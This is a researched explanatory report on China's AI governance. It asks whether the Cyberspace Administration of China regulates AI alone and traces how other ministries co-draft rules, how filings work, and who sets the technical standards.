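# Is the Cyberspace Administration China's only AI regulator?

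## The claim and the agency it is about

China has no general law on artificial intelligence. The national legislature put one on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The authorities have instead issued narrower rules, each for one kind of product: recommendation algorithms (2021), deep synthesis (2022), generative AI services such as chatbots (2023), labels on AI-made content (2025) and, most recently, services that imitate a human personality. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound or video.

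The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator, led the drafting of most of these rules and runs the filing system that goes with them. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission. News stories and legal guides often name only the CAC, so a reader could easily conclude that it governs Chinese AI by itself.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that the CAC alone governs AI in China, and the weak form is that the CAC is the lead regulator but other bodies are also involved. The two are easy to confuse because the same everyday shorthand fits both.

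MLex's *China plans tighter cyber, AI oversight under new five-year strategy, official says* (2025), a news summary of 3 December 2025, uses "China" in its headline to mean "China's internet regulator", whose director was describing the CAC's own plans. ChinaTechNews' *China Approves Massive Wave of AI Services* (2026), from 10 July, also uses "China" for the CAC when reporting the agency's list of newly filed products. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the state news agency's report of 2 September on a campaign against AI misuse, calls the CAC simply "the regulator" and mentions no other national authority. In legal writing, Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) abbreviates two regulations to "CAC Algorithm Recommendation Rules" and "CAC Deep Synthesis Rules", although other ministries also signed both. Wikipedia's article *Artificial intelligence industry in China*,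 in a version from March 2026, credits the generative AI rules of 2023 to the CAC alone.

None of these texts calls the CAC the "sole" or "only" regulator, and most are fair individually. The CAC ran the September campaign, for example, so a reporter covering it had no need to list the ministries that weren't involved. The claim that the CAC is the only regulator comes from reading many such stories in a row.

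Writers who describe the whole system tend to call the CAC the lead regulator rather than the only one. *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS, calls it the "primary and lead authority" in a sentence that also describes several bodies sharing the work. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes the CAC as leading on generative AI and algorithms through piecemeal rules. Matt Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, called it the "clear leader" of the first wave of AI regulation.

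### The jobs of a regulator

Part of the trouble is the word "regulator", which covers several jobs that need not sit in one office:

- drafting rules
- taking filings from companies and checking them
- setting technical standards, which turn a vague duty (keep the training data safe, say) into something an engineer can test
- punishing breaches
- policing one sector, such as medicine or broadcasting, including the AI in it
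- coordinating policy, so that ministries do not work against each other

The strong claim would be true only if the CAC did all six alone. A company that puts a medical chatbot online could well deal with a different authority for each one.

These are the other bodies a reader will meet, with roles as CMS and Sheehan describe them:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is responsible for industry, telecoms and industrial uses of AI.
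- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a technical think tank under MIIT whose experts have worked closely with the CAC.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) handles research policy and oversaw the early AI ethics principles.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) is the competition and consumer protection authority, and also deals with national standards for AI products.
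- The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the police ministry.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency, and since 2023 apparently the coordinator of AI policy across ministries.
- TC260 is the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, including those for generative AI.
- CNCERT, a cybersecurity coordination centre, works under the CAC.
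- The Standardization Administration of China helps to plan national standards; HSF Kramer list it among the issuers of a 2024 guideline on standards for the AI industry.
- The authorities for education, health, transport, energy, broadcasting and the press each look after AI in their own field.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs leads AI diplomacy, the Ministry of Commerce deals with export controls, and the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities.

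The State Council, roughly China's cabinet, and the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, rank above the ministries. Party commissions oversee both the ministries and the CAC, and the CAC's tie to its commission is unusually close.

### One office with two names

The CAC grew out of the party's propaganda system. The legal scholar Jamie Horsley traced its history in *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese digital policy. In May 2011 the State Council's general office set up a State Internet Information Office inside the council's information office, which was the government name of the party's External Propaganda Office. The new unit was to coordinate the efforts of many agencies to clean up the internet, manage online news and content, and investigate and punish offending websites.

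Its standing changed in 2014, when the party formed a leading group for cybersecurity and "informatization" (roughly, the spread of digital technology), chaired by Xi Jinping, and merged the internet office with the group's general office. In August the State Council authorised the reorganised body to manage online content and enforce the law on it. Its English name became Cyberspace Administration of China, while its Chinese name stayed the same.

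In March 2018 the party raised the leading group to a full commission, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. A State Council notice that month described the CAC as "a single institution with two nameplates" and placed it among the institutions directly under the party's Central Committee. So the commission's office and the CAC are one organisation. It uses the state name when it fines a company or meets foreign officials, and the party name for party business, though Horsley found the two hard to separate. In 2022 the CAC's website listed its director first as deputy head of the party's propaganda department and third as director of the CAC.

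This position gives the CAC a reach that an ordinary ministry lacks. Xi used to chair the commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now, which Sheehan calls "a quite direct line to real power". It also makes the CAC harder to hold to account. As of 2022, the CAC did not publish its internal structure, its budget or the annual disclosure report required of administrative agencies. Horsley could find no lawsuit against the central office. In 2019 a court held that its Harbin counterpart was not an administrative organ that people could sue, but a year later the Shanghai office appeared as a defendant and seems not to have objected.

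The commission's members come from across the party and the government, so other departments are represented even at the top of the CAC's own chain of command.

### Its powers in law

Three statutes extended the CAC's responsibilities beyond content. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 gave it the task of planning and coordinating cybersecurity work among agencies with overlapping jurisdiction. The Data Security Law of 2021 added responsibility for coordinating online data security and, together with State Council departments, controlling exports of important data. The Personal Information Protection Law of the same year put it in charge of planning, coordinating and supervising the protection of personal information. Much of this authority is to coordinate other agencies, which implies that they regulate too.

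The CAC's power to write binding rules of its own is less clear. Under China's Legislation Law, State Council ministries and agencies usually write binding "departmental rules", and the CAC is not part of the State Council. Horsley concluded in 2022 that the CAC's direct rulemaking power was unclear outside two areas, online content and cross-border data transfer. She also noticed that the Personal Information Protection Law uses the term "CAC provisions" where Chinese statutes normally use "departmental rules", as if the two were different.

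The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has acted even when its legal authority was unclear. On 2 July 2021 it opened its first cybersecurity review, against the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange. Existing rules did not clearly cover foreign share listings. On 10 July the CAC published draft rules that covered them, and in 2022 it fined DiDi $1.2 billion.

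Later law has only partly settled the question. In March 2023 the legislature amended article 91 of the Legislation Law so that bodies "prescribed by national law" may also issue departmental rules. According to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), the change accommodates party bodies with a nominal state identity. It gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, which got its rulemaking power from the Cryptography Law, but does not mention the CAC. The amendment removes the objection that a body outside the State Council cannot make such rules, but leaves open which national law, if any, prescribes the CAC as the rule-maker for AI.

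The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026 and the first version to address AI, is the obvious place to look for the CAC's authority to make AI rules. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) says the law requires ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments, while Legal 500 finds no detailed duties, only a statutory basis for later rules. Neither says that the legislature gave AI rulemaking to the CAC by name. This gap probably matters less in practice because ordinary ministries signed the AI rules, and nobody doubts that a ministry can issue departmental rules.

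The CAC's authority is firmer on enforcement. Its 2017 enforcement procedures covered only online content. A September 2022 draft extended them to cybersecurity, data security and personal information, as DigiChina reported at the time, and the final version took effect on 1 June 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert. WilmerHale's *China’s CAC Promulgates Administrative Law Enforcement Procedures* (2023) explains that the final version allows cyberspace offices from the county level upward to impose penalties.

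### What companies file, and where

The best argument for the shorthand is that a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public deals first with cyberspace offices.

Services must file if they have "public opinion" properties or the capacity for "social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover most things the public can read or talk to. There are two main filings. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, call the combination "dual filing".

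The algorithm filing is the older requirement and dates from the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. The provider tells the central CAC how it trained and deploys the algorithm, including which datasets it used, and completes a security self-assessment. Once the algorithm is on the registry, the CAC publishes a shortened version of the entry. Providers file for each algorithm rather than each product, so some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app.

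The newer one is the generative AI filing, under the 2023 rules. Here the provider starts at the cyberspace office of its own province, and the filing reaches completion at the national CAC. Yin and colleagues give the example of a product that combines a generative model with a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm. The model needs a generative AI filing, and the other two components need algorithm filings. Between them the two procedures oblige the developer to disclose:

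- its risk management and data protection
- technical documentation and record keeping
- how it explains the system's workings to users
- what human oversight there is
- test results for robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity
- how it moderates content

An app that only calls someone else's filed model, for instance through an API, goes through a lighter procedure. The local cyberspace office registers it, and no separate filing with the national office is needed. Once an app is live, its provider must show users, in a prominent place or on the product page, which model it runs on and that model's filing or launch number.

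In practice, "filing" with the CAC is closer to the approval described in headlines than to simply submitting a form. Yin and colleagues report that the CAC is more wary of products that depend on foreign software or infrastructure, and that it may take down public services that have not filed, especially those with many users or illegal content. AI companion services that reach one million registered users must also undergo a CAC security assessment. App stores must check compliance before listing a service.

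ChinaTechNews gave a running total of 988 services in July 2026. The official notice of 20 November from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that by 31 October 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing and local offices had registered another 955 apps or functions. In September and October alone, 133 services completed the filing, including three that run on phones and one that offers human-like interaction. The notice's opening sentence says that cyberspace offices do this work "together with relevant departments", which it does not name, but companies file with the CAC.

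The CAC also tends to be the first agency to put its name on a rule. It published the April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules under its name alone, and other ministries co-signed the final version. Sheehan describes this as the usual pattern. Rules make news when the draft comes out, so anyone reporting on them then will see only one agency's name.

Even careful specialists call the CAC "the regulator". *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's 2026 guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, labels it "The Regulator" and describes it as lead author and enforcer of the binding rules. The same list labels the NDRC "The Coordinator" and MIIT "Tech Support", so Sheehan is dividing the work among agencies and assigning binding regulation to the CAC.

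Sheehan's earlier studies are also deliberately limited in scope. The second, for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), covers only rules that the CAC drafted for public-facing online algorithms and generative AI, and mentions that fields such as autonomous vehicles and medicine have their own policies. The CAC will appear central in every case selected this way. Sheehan had already wondered in 2023 whether the agency, which exists to control online content, could keep its lead once regulation moved on to self-driving cars, financial technology or frontier research.

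## How the main AI rules were drafted and signed

By the time the CAC publishes a draft AI rule under its own name, a lot of other people have worked on it. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, reconstructed how the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis came about, in part by talking to advisers who had helped with the drafting. Most of the process happens behind closed doors, so the account has gaps, but the order of the steps is fairly clear:

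1. One bureau of the CAC writes a text with the help of outside experts.
2. The CAC's other bureaus comment on it.
3. Other ministries and agencies comment.
4. The CAC publishes a draft, and anyone may send in comments.
5. The ministries and agencies comment again, on a revised version.
6. The final text comes out, sometimes with other bodies as co-signatories, meaning that they issue it jointly with the CAC.

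The ministries see the text twice, once before the public does and once after. Comparing a public draft with the final version can therefore miss a ministry's influence, because any wording it secured in the first round was already in the draft published under the CAC's name.

### Where a draft comes from

The CAC has long experience of controlling online content but less in-house expertise in the technical and legal details of AI. It therefore relies on universities, think tanks and companies, and may consult more than one hundred experts on a single regulation. Some only offer general ideas, while others write parts of the text. The CAC sometimes sets up a formal "expert drafting small group" but at other times works with experts less formally.

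Which experts have a say depends partly on which of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus is in charge. The final text does not name the bureau, but Sheehan infers it from the address for public comments. On that basis, the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law drafted the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, and the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau drafted the first version of the generative AI rules. By the same method, a third bureau appears to have drafted the rules on human-like AI, because the public draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), gave the Network Management Technology Bureau's address for comments.

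The subjects of the rules came from events outside the CAC. In 2017 the website of the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, attacked the news app Toutiao for letting an algorithm choose what people read. In 2019 a video in which one actress's face replaced another's went viral and set off a debate about deepfakes. Late that year the CAC issued two rules that dealt with parts of both problems. The culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator co-signed one. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a long list of matters for legislation. Sheehan counts this as a success for the CAC, which had by then made itself the go-to regulator for both technologies.

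Companies and journalists also influenced the drafts. The term "deep synthesis" comes from a May 2020 report by the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, which wanted a less alarming word than "deepfake". State media had never used the term before. The recommendation rules also protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, a subject with no obvious connection to the CAC's interest in content. Advisers told Sheehan that a 2020 magazine exposé of the dangers facing food-delivery riders prompted these protections.

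### Who signed

The table lists the main rules and two pieces of guidance. A dash means the accounts of the document mention no public draft.

| Document | Public draft | Final version | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding opinions on algorithms (September 2021) | – | CAC, Central Propaganda Department, Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, MPS, Ministry of Culture and Tourism, SAMR, National Radio and Television Administration | No |
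| Recommendation algorithms (December 2021) | CAC | CAC, MIIT, MPS, SAMR | Yes |
| Deep synthesis (November 2022) | CAC | CAC, MIIT, MPS | Yes |
| Generative AI services (July 2023) | CAC | CAC, NDRC, Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, MPS, National Radio and Television Administration | Yes |
| Labels on AI-made content (March 2025) | CAC | CAC, MIIT, MPS, National Radio and Television Administration | Yes |
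| Human-like AI services (April 2026) | CAC | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, MPS, SAMR | Yes |
| Opinions on AI agents (May 2026) | – | CAC, NDRC, MIIT | No |

The names of the bodies that signed the 2021 and 2023 rules come from the official texts, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021) and *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). For the human-like AI rules, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), list the same five bodies.

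The binding documents create duties for companies. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) classes the 2021 rule as a departmental rule that applies nationwide, and the four bodies issued it as a numbered order that includes fines. The "opinions" are guidance. DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021) gives the text of the 2021 guidance, which is addressed to provincial offices, sets goals for about three years and contains no fines. The May 2026 document on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, is similar. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as high-level opinions that prepare for a policy framework.

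MIIT signed everything in the table, and the police ministry signed every binding rule. The other signatories vary with the subject. For instance, the broadcasting regulator signed the rules on generated content and on labels, and SAMR signed again in 2026, for the rules on AI companions, after not signing the previous three.

For both the 2021 rule and the 2023 generative AI rules, the CAC decided on the text and the other agencies consented to it. According to the official text of the 2021 rule, an internal CAC meeting adopted it on 16 November, MIIT, MPS and SAMR "agreed", and the heads of all four agencies signed it on 31 December. The generative AI rules followed the same formula, with a CAC meeting on 23 May 2023 and seven signatures on 10 July. The other agencies took between six and seven weeks to consent each time, though on paper they could have refused.

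### What signing changed in the 2021 rule

The recommendation rules are the best place to check whether co-signing affects a rule or is only a courtesy, because both the draft and the final text exist in English, as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) and DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

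The clearest change is in Article 3. In the August draft, the CAC and its local offices alone were responsible for supervision and law enforcement. In the final version, the CAC has "overall coordination", and the telecoms, police and market authorities, which also signed the rule, gained the power to supervise algorithms within their own remits. The final version also lets any of the four authorities impose the rule's fines, which only cyberspace offices could do under the draft, and raises the maximum from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan. The four share the power to interpret the rule.

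The better-known example is the competition clause, Article 15 of the final version, which forbids providers to use algorithms to restrict other internet companies unreasonably, obstruct their services, or engage in monopoly or improper competition. Sheehan thinks this is "likely directly attributable" to SAMR's joining as a co-signatory. SAMR was in the middle of an antitrust campaign against China's big platform companies. Graham Webster had made the same connection in DigiChina's summary of the changes, also qualifying it with "likely". Both infer SAMR's role from the timing and the subject, and neither cites a document or a participant as evidence that SAMR asked for the clause.

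The inference is reasonable but somewhat too strong. Article 13 of the August draft already prohibited "self-preferencing" and "improper competition", so the CAC was addressing the subject before SAMR signed. The signed version added a ban on monopoly and more specific wording about rival services, and gave the subject its own article. Such a clause can also appear without SAMR's signature, as in the 2023 generative AI rules, which ban monopoly and unfair competition.

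Another change supports Sheehan's view. The draft let cyberspace offices fine a company for improper competition under the rule itself. The final version leaves breaches of Article 15 to the responsible authority under other existing laws, which for monopoly would naturally mean SAMR and the Anti-Monopoly Law. An antitrust agency that wanted to protect its jurisdiction would ask for something like this. The evidence is circumstantial, but SAMR probably expanded a clause that the CAC had started.

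The clause on delivery workers, by contrast, was already in the August draft as Article 17, so no co-signatory added it afterwards. But that July, SAMR and the CAC had together led seven agencies in issuing guidance on delivery workers, which included a demand for less punishing algorithms. Comparing the draft with the final text cannot show this earlier work.

### Influence without a signature

MOST did not sign the recommendation rules, but they include one of its favourite ideas, "technology ethics review". Article 7 of the final rules lists it among the internal systems a provider must have. The August list did not include it.

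In *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, Sheehan (2022) described three approaches to AI that different parts of the bureaucracy were promoting. The CAC wrote rules for online algorithms, mainly out of concern about public opinion. CAICT, the think tank under MIIT, worked on tools to test and certify "trustworthy AI". MOST's approach, ethics review, was the lightest of the three. It published ethical principles and asked universities, laboratories and companies to set up committees to apply them.

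Sheehan thought the CAC was clearly in the strongest position because it had the most mature approach and the most bureaucratic weight, and its hands-on style suited the political mood. But it could not do everything by itself. For example, its rules require companies to explain how their algorithms work, and Sheehan expected CAICT to provide the tools for judging those explanations. Sheehan thought a ministry like MIIT might take over if the CAC lost its lead in newer fields.

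The guiding opinions of September 2021 brought these competitors together. The CAC was the lead author, but the document also refers to trustworthy algorithms and ethics review, which Sheehan judged to be "likely" additions for the other two camps. MOST did sign this guidance, which came out three weeks after the draft recommendation rules and three months before the final ones. The guidance is the most likely route by which ethics review reached Article 7, though no source confirms this. If so, a ministry can shape a binding rule through earlier guidance or consultation without signing it.

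### The generative AI rules, before and after

The 2023 rules changed more between draft and final version than any other in the table. Sheehan described the April draft while the argument about it was still going on, and thought some of its demands might be impossible to meet. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, and the accountants' briefing PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) compared it with what followed. Together with the official text they give these differences:

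| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| After unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months | Correct the problem, for instance by retraining; no deadline |
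| Systems not offered to the public | Not clearly excluded | Excluded |
| Penalties | Include fines and termination of the service | No fines beyond those in existing laws; suspension in serious cases |
| Support for the industry | Little | New articles on innovation, chips, computing power and public data |

The first two rows matter most to a developer. Language models make false statements, and nobody can guarantee that a training set scraped from millions of websites is accurate. A duty to guarantee truth would have put every chatbot in breach from launch, but a company can comply with a duty to take effective measures. The exclusion in the fourth row exempts a laboratory or company that only uses a model internally.

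Who obtained these changes is much less clear. Zou and Zhang credit feedback from the public consultation, and PwC also says the final version absorbed comments from many parties. Sheehan mentions "bureaucratic wrangling" as well as debate among scholars and companies. None of them names a ministry that pressed for a particular change.

The final version cites a new legal basis, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which is close to MOST's work. Its new articles on computing power, chips and data fit the work of the NDRC and MIIT. All three agencies signed, which hints that they were responsible for the softer, more supportive text, by the same reasoning that credits SAMR with the competition clause.

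But many people outside government wanted the same thing. The legal scholar Wang Liming argued that the greatest danger for China was falling behind in the technology. Companies had obvious reasons to object to the draft, and the CAC may simply have accepted that it had asked for the impossible. When ministries, scholars and companies all want the same change, a list of signatories doesn't show how much influence each had. The dates are also inconclusive. Comments closed on 10 May and the CAC's meeting adopted the rules on 23 May, which suggests that it decided quickly, unless the text changed again before the ministers signed in July.

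Article 16 of the final version is firmer evidence of shared authority. It makes eight kinds of agency responsible for managing generative AI services, each within its own remit: cyberspace, development and reform, education, science and technology, industry, police, broadcasting, and press and publishing. The press and publishing agency is included even though it did not sign the rules.

For the human-like AI rules, the CAC proposed sharing the work from the start. Its draft of 27 December 2025 already described the CAC's role as overall coordination, wording that was added to the 2021 rule only in the final version. The scope narrowed before the five bodies issued the rules on 10 April 2026. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally, while the final version, in City-Yuwa's translation, covers only continuing emotional interaction. As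 in 2023, no public record shows who wanted the change.

The CAC still sometimes issues drafts in its name alone. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) lists another CAC draft from the same spring, on digital virtual humans, that the agency released for comment by itself.

### Leader and hub

Sheehan calls the CAC a "hub" in a 2023 study. The CAC borrows experts from think tanks under MIIT and MOST, and it gains ministries' support and help with enforcement by bringing them in as co-signatories. "Hub" fits the texts better than "sole regulator" or "equal partner" does.

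The study also noted that MOST had signed neither of the first two binding rules, and suggested that the ministry might become more prominent as regulation shifted from online content to model training. The study came out on 10 July 2023, the day MOST's minister and six other officials signed the generative AI rules.

The 2024 study covers only CAC-drafted rules, so it cannot show what share of all Chinese AI regulation the agency is responsible for. The table of signatories above has a similar bias because the CAC signed every document in it. The 2023 study had a wider scope, covering national documents aimed mainly at AI or algorithms. The CAC led four of the documents in the study's overview, and another five came from the State Council, the party's Central Committee and an expert committee connected to MOST. Sheehan found the concrete requirements for companies in the CAC-led documents.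 Even this wider selection left out local rules on self-driving vehicles and policies to promote the industry.

In these studies, Sheehan was responding to misconceptions other than the idea of a sole regulator. The 2023 study disputes the belief that Xi Jinping personally makes every important decision. Sheehan saw little sign of this in AI, because state media had not described Xi as directing the regulations and the texts lacked the uncompromising tone typical of his interventions. The 2024 study attributes more of the work of shaping the rules to mid-level officials, academics, engineers, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies than to the party leadership, whose edicts many foreigners assume to be their source.

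## Who writes the standards and who enforces the rules

The 2023 rules on generative AI require chatbot providers to take effective measures to improve their training data and answers, but leave it to technical standards to define how good these must be. For generative AI, those standards come mainly from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. Whether TC260 belongs to the CAC matters because, if it does, one agency drafts the rules, sets the standards for meeting them and judges whether providers comply.

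### From a legal duty to a test

In February 2024 TC260 published *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. The document describes tests for bias, privacy violations, copyright infringement and politically forbidden content, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 study of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes. It puts numbers on the legal duty:

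- The provider samples each source of training data before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.
- The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination and breaches of business ethics.
- Testers put at least 1,000 of those questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
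- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer.

The last requirement stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system and history, so the model can't pass by avoiding politics either. A provider may run the tests itself or hire an outside assessor, and it submits the results with its filing.

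TC260 has since turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory. But TC260 published it to support the filing of large models, according to SESEC's *China's Standardization of Artificial Intelligence Security* (2025), a report by a European-funded project that follows Chinese standards. A provider could presumably try to prove its safety in some other way, but few are likely to, because they would have to persuade the cyberspace office handling their filing.

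Two companion standards cover training data and data annotation (labelling examples for a model to learn from). In September 2025 TC260 was also working on a standard for services that call someone else's model, which go through the lighter registration procedure.

Most Chinese AI standards are much less exact. At TC260's own meeting that month, experts complained that most standards stated principles without measurable criteria. They also said that most AI security standards were voluntary, with unclear penalties, and that many smaller companies complied superficially or ignored them. These problems are probably less severe for the generative AI standard because a public chatbot needs a completed filing.

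TC260 wrote a mandatory standard for labelling AI-made content, GB 45438-2025. It took effect in September 2025 and supports the labelling rules that the CAC and three other bodies issued that March. TC260 relies on outsiders for much of the drafting. For example, SESEC (2024) reported from a TC260 meeting that Ren Kui of Zhejiang University was one of the labelling standard's drafters.

### Who controls TC260

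Sources differ on which agencies oversee TC260. Sheehan's 2026 guide places it under the CAC. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* places it under the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which SAMR administers. SESEC placed it under the CAC, the SAC and MIIT in 2024, and under SAMR and the CAC in 2025. In 2016, the lawyers Stratford and Luo wrote that the SAC and the CAC jointly supervised it.

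These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because different agencies hold different positions in the committee:

| Position | Who holds it | Agency behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | SAC | SAMR |
| Chair | Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC | CAC |
| Secretariat | China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) | MIIT |

The SAC's position follows from its general authority. The State Council authorises SAMR and the SAC to manage national standardisation as a whole, according to SESEC's *Who is who in the Chinese standardization*. Wang was chairing TC260 in late 2024 and is listed as chairman on the agenda of its spring 2026 meeting, which SESEC (2026) attended. A SAMR official spoke directly after him. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) identifies CESI as TC260's secretariat, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* places CESI under MIIT.

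TC260 may well be organised like TC609, the committee for data standards, with the CAC guiding its professional work. Under TC609's charter, the SAC leads the committee and issues its official seal. The National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC, guides its professional work, and CESI provides the secretariat. TC609 is not a legal person. It prepares standards and organises their submission for approval, which implies that another body approves them.

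In August 2016 the CAC, the SAC and the quality inspection authority of the time issued joint guidelines on cybersecurity standards. Mondaq's *China releases guidelines to strengthen cybersecurity standardisation* summarised them as making TC260 solely responsible for reviewing, approving and releasing national standards in the field. This common description slightly overstates TC260's authority if the committee follows the TC609 model, under which it alone would prepare the standards but would still need the SAC's consent.

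TC260 is therefore not formally under the CAC, but the CAC largely sets its direction on AI. The CAC supplies the chair, and the main AI standards exist to make the CAC's rules workable. The SAC and MIIT's institute could still delay standards or press for changes, though no published account describes either doing so.

### The AI working group and the safety framework

Until 2026, AI shared a TC260 working group with other new technologies, such as quantum computing and blockchain. At its spring meeting in Zhuhai from 31 March to 3 April, the committee set up Working Group 9 (WG9) for AI security alone. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs the government-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and is a prominent Chinese voice on severe AI risks. WG9 has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens.

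The group's first meeting dealt with eight proposals for new standards and five already under development. Two of the projects would be mandatory, and in both the group's work closely follows the CAC's.

One draft standard sets security requirements for human-like AI services. Work on it began alongside the CAC's draft rules so that the two would match, and it must now be revised to fit the final rules of April 2026. WG9's leaders expect it to be approved for publication in April 2027.

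The CAC itself proposed the other standard, on AI agents, and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile leads the drafting. It would cover agents from design to maintenance and require human intervention in high-risk operations, activity logs and emergency shutdown. Some participants objected that nobody had clearly defined an "intelligent agent" and that binding requirements might hold back an immature technology. The CAC can propose a mandatory standard, but it has to take the proposal through a committee where companies raise objections.

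TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks and suggests measures against them. The first version came out in September 2024. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* compares it to the voluntary risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and finds that it gives little concrete guidance on how to carry out its recommendations. The framework is broader than the test for chatbots and covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over advanced systems. An early draft of the February 2024 document had mentioned long-term risks, such as AI that deceives people or helps to make biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard left them out.

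Version 2.0 followed in September 2025, and Sheehan names CNCERT, the CAC's coordination centre, as its co-publisher. The new version adds work on grading risks by severity. It also rearranges the catalogue so that the social effects of using AI, such as lost jobs and emotional dependence on chatbots, are no longer mixed with technical failures but have their own category.

The framework is not binding, but it guides what TC260 does next. Sheehan describes its list of risks as the roadmap for new batches of technical standards, many of them led by WG9. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses TC260 and yearly updates of the framework to keep its influence while holding back from new binding rules. The CAC has since led new binding rules, in April 2026, but the point about how it keeps its influence still looks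 right.

In May 2026 TC260 also moved into ethics, which had mainly been MOST's subject. Its *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* cover the development, provision and use of AI and call for human leadership over AI systems. The World Internet Conference (2026) reported that the guidelines are a "principle-based and reference technical document", so they too are voluntary.

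### MIIT's committees and laboratories

MIIT has more influence over standards than its role in TC260 suggests. A second national committee, TC28, covers information technology in general. SESEC's *SACTC28 5th Committee Roster* (2026) lists a chairman and three of five vice chairmen from MIIT. The other two vice chairmen are from the military's equipment department and the defence industry agency, and none is from the CAC. TC28's subcommittee on AI, SC42, writes basic and technical standards and some on risk management and trustworthiness, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), so its work is close to TC260's. CESI also runs SC42's secretariat.

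Four bodies jointly issued the overall plan for AI standards, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). MIIT is listed first, followed by the CAC, the NDRC and the SAC. The plan covers standards for AI technology and for its use in different industries. In practice, the CAC has the most influence over security standards and MIIT over industrial ones.

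MIIT also has a think tank, CAICT, which runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The alliance is open to companies, universities and state bodies. MIIT, the NDRC, MOST and the CAC guided its founding in 2017. By November 2024 it had 1,102 members and 36 working groups and committees, according to SESEC's *Standardization at China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)* (2024).

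In early 2019, when the CAC first needed to understand recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, it asked this alliance to set up a "Cyberspace Technical Committee" on AI and online content. CAICT led the committee together with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Sheehan's 2024 study reconstructs the committee's first year from a slide deck on the alliance's website. That year, the committee worked on both topics and on the use of AI to detect illegal content, and held workshops with academics and the big platform companies.

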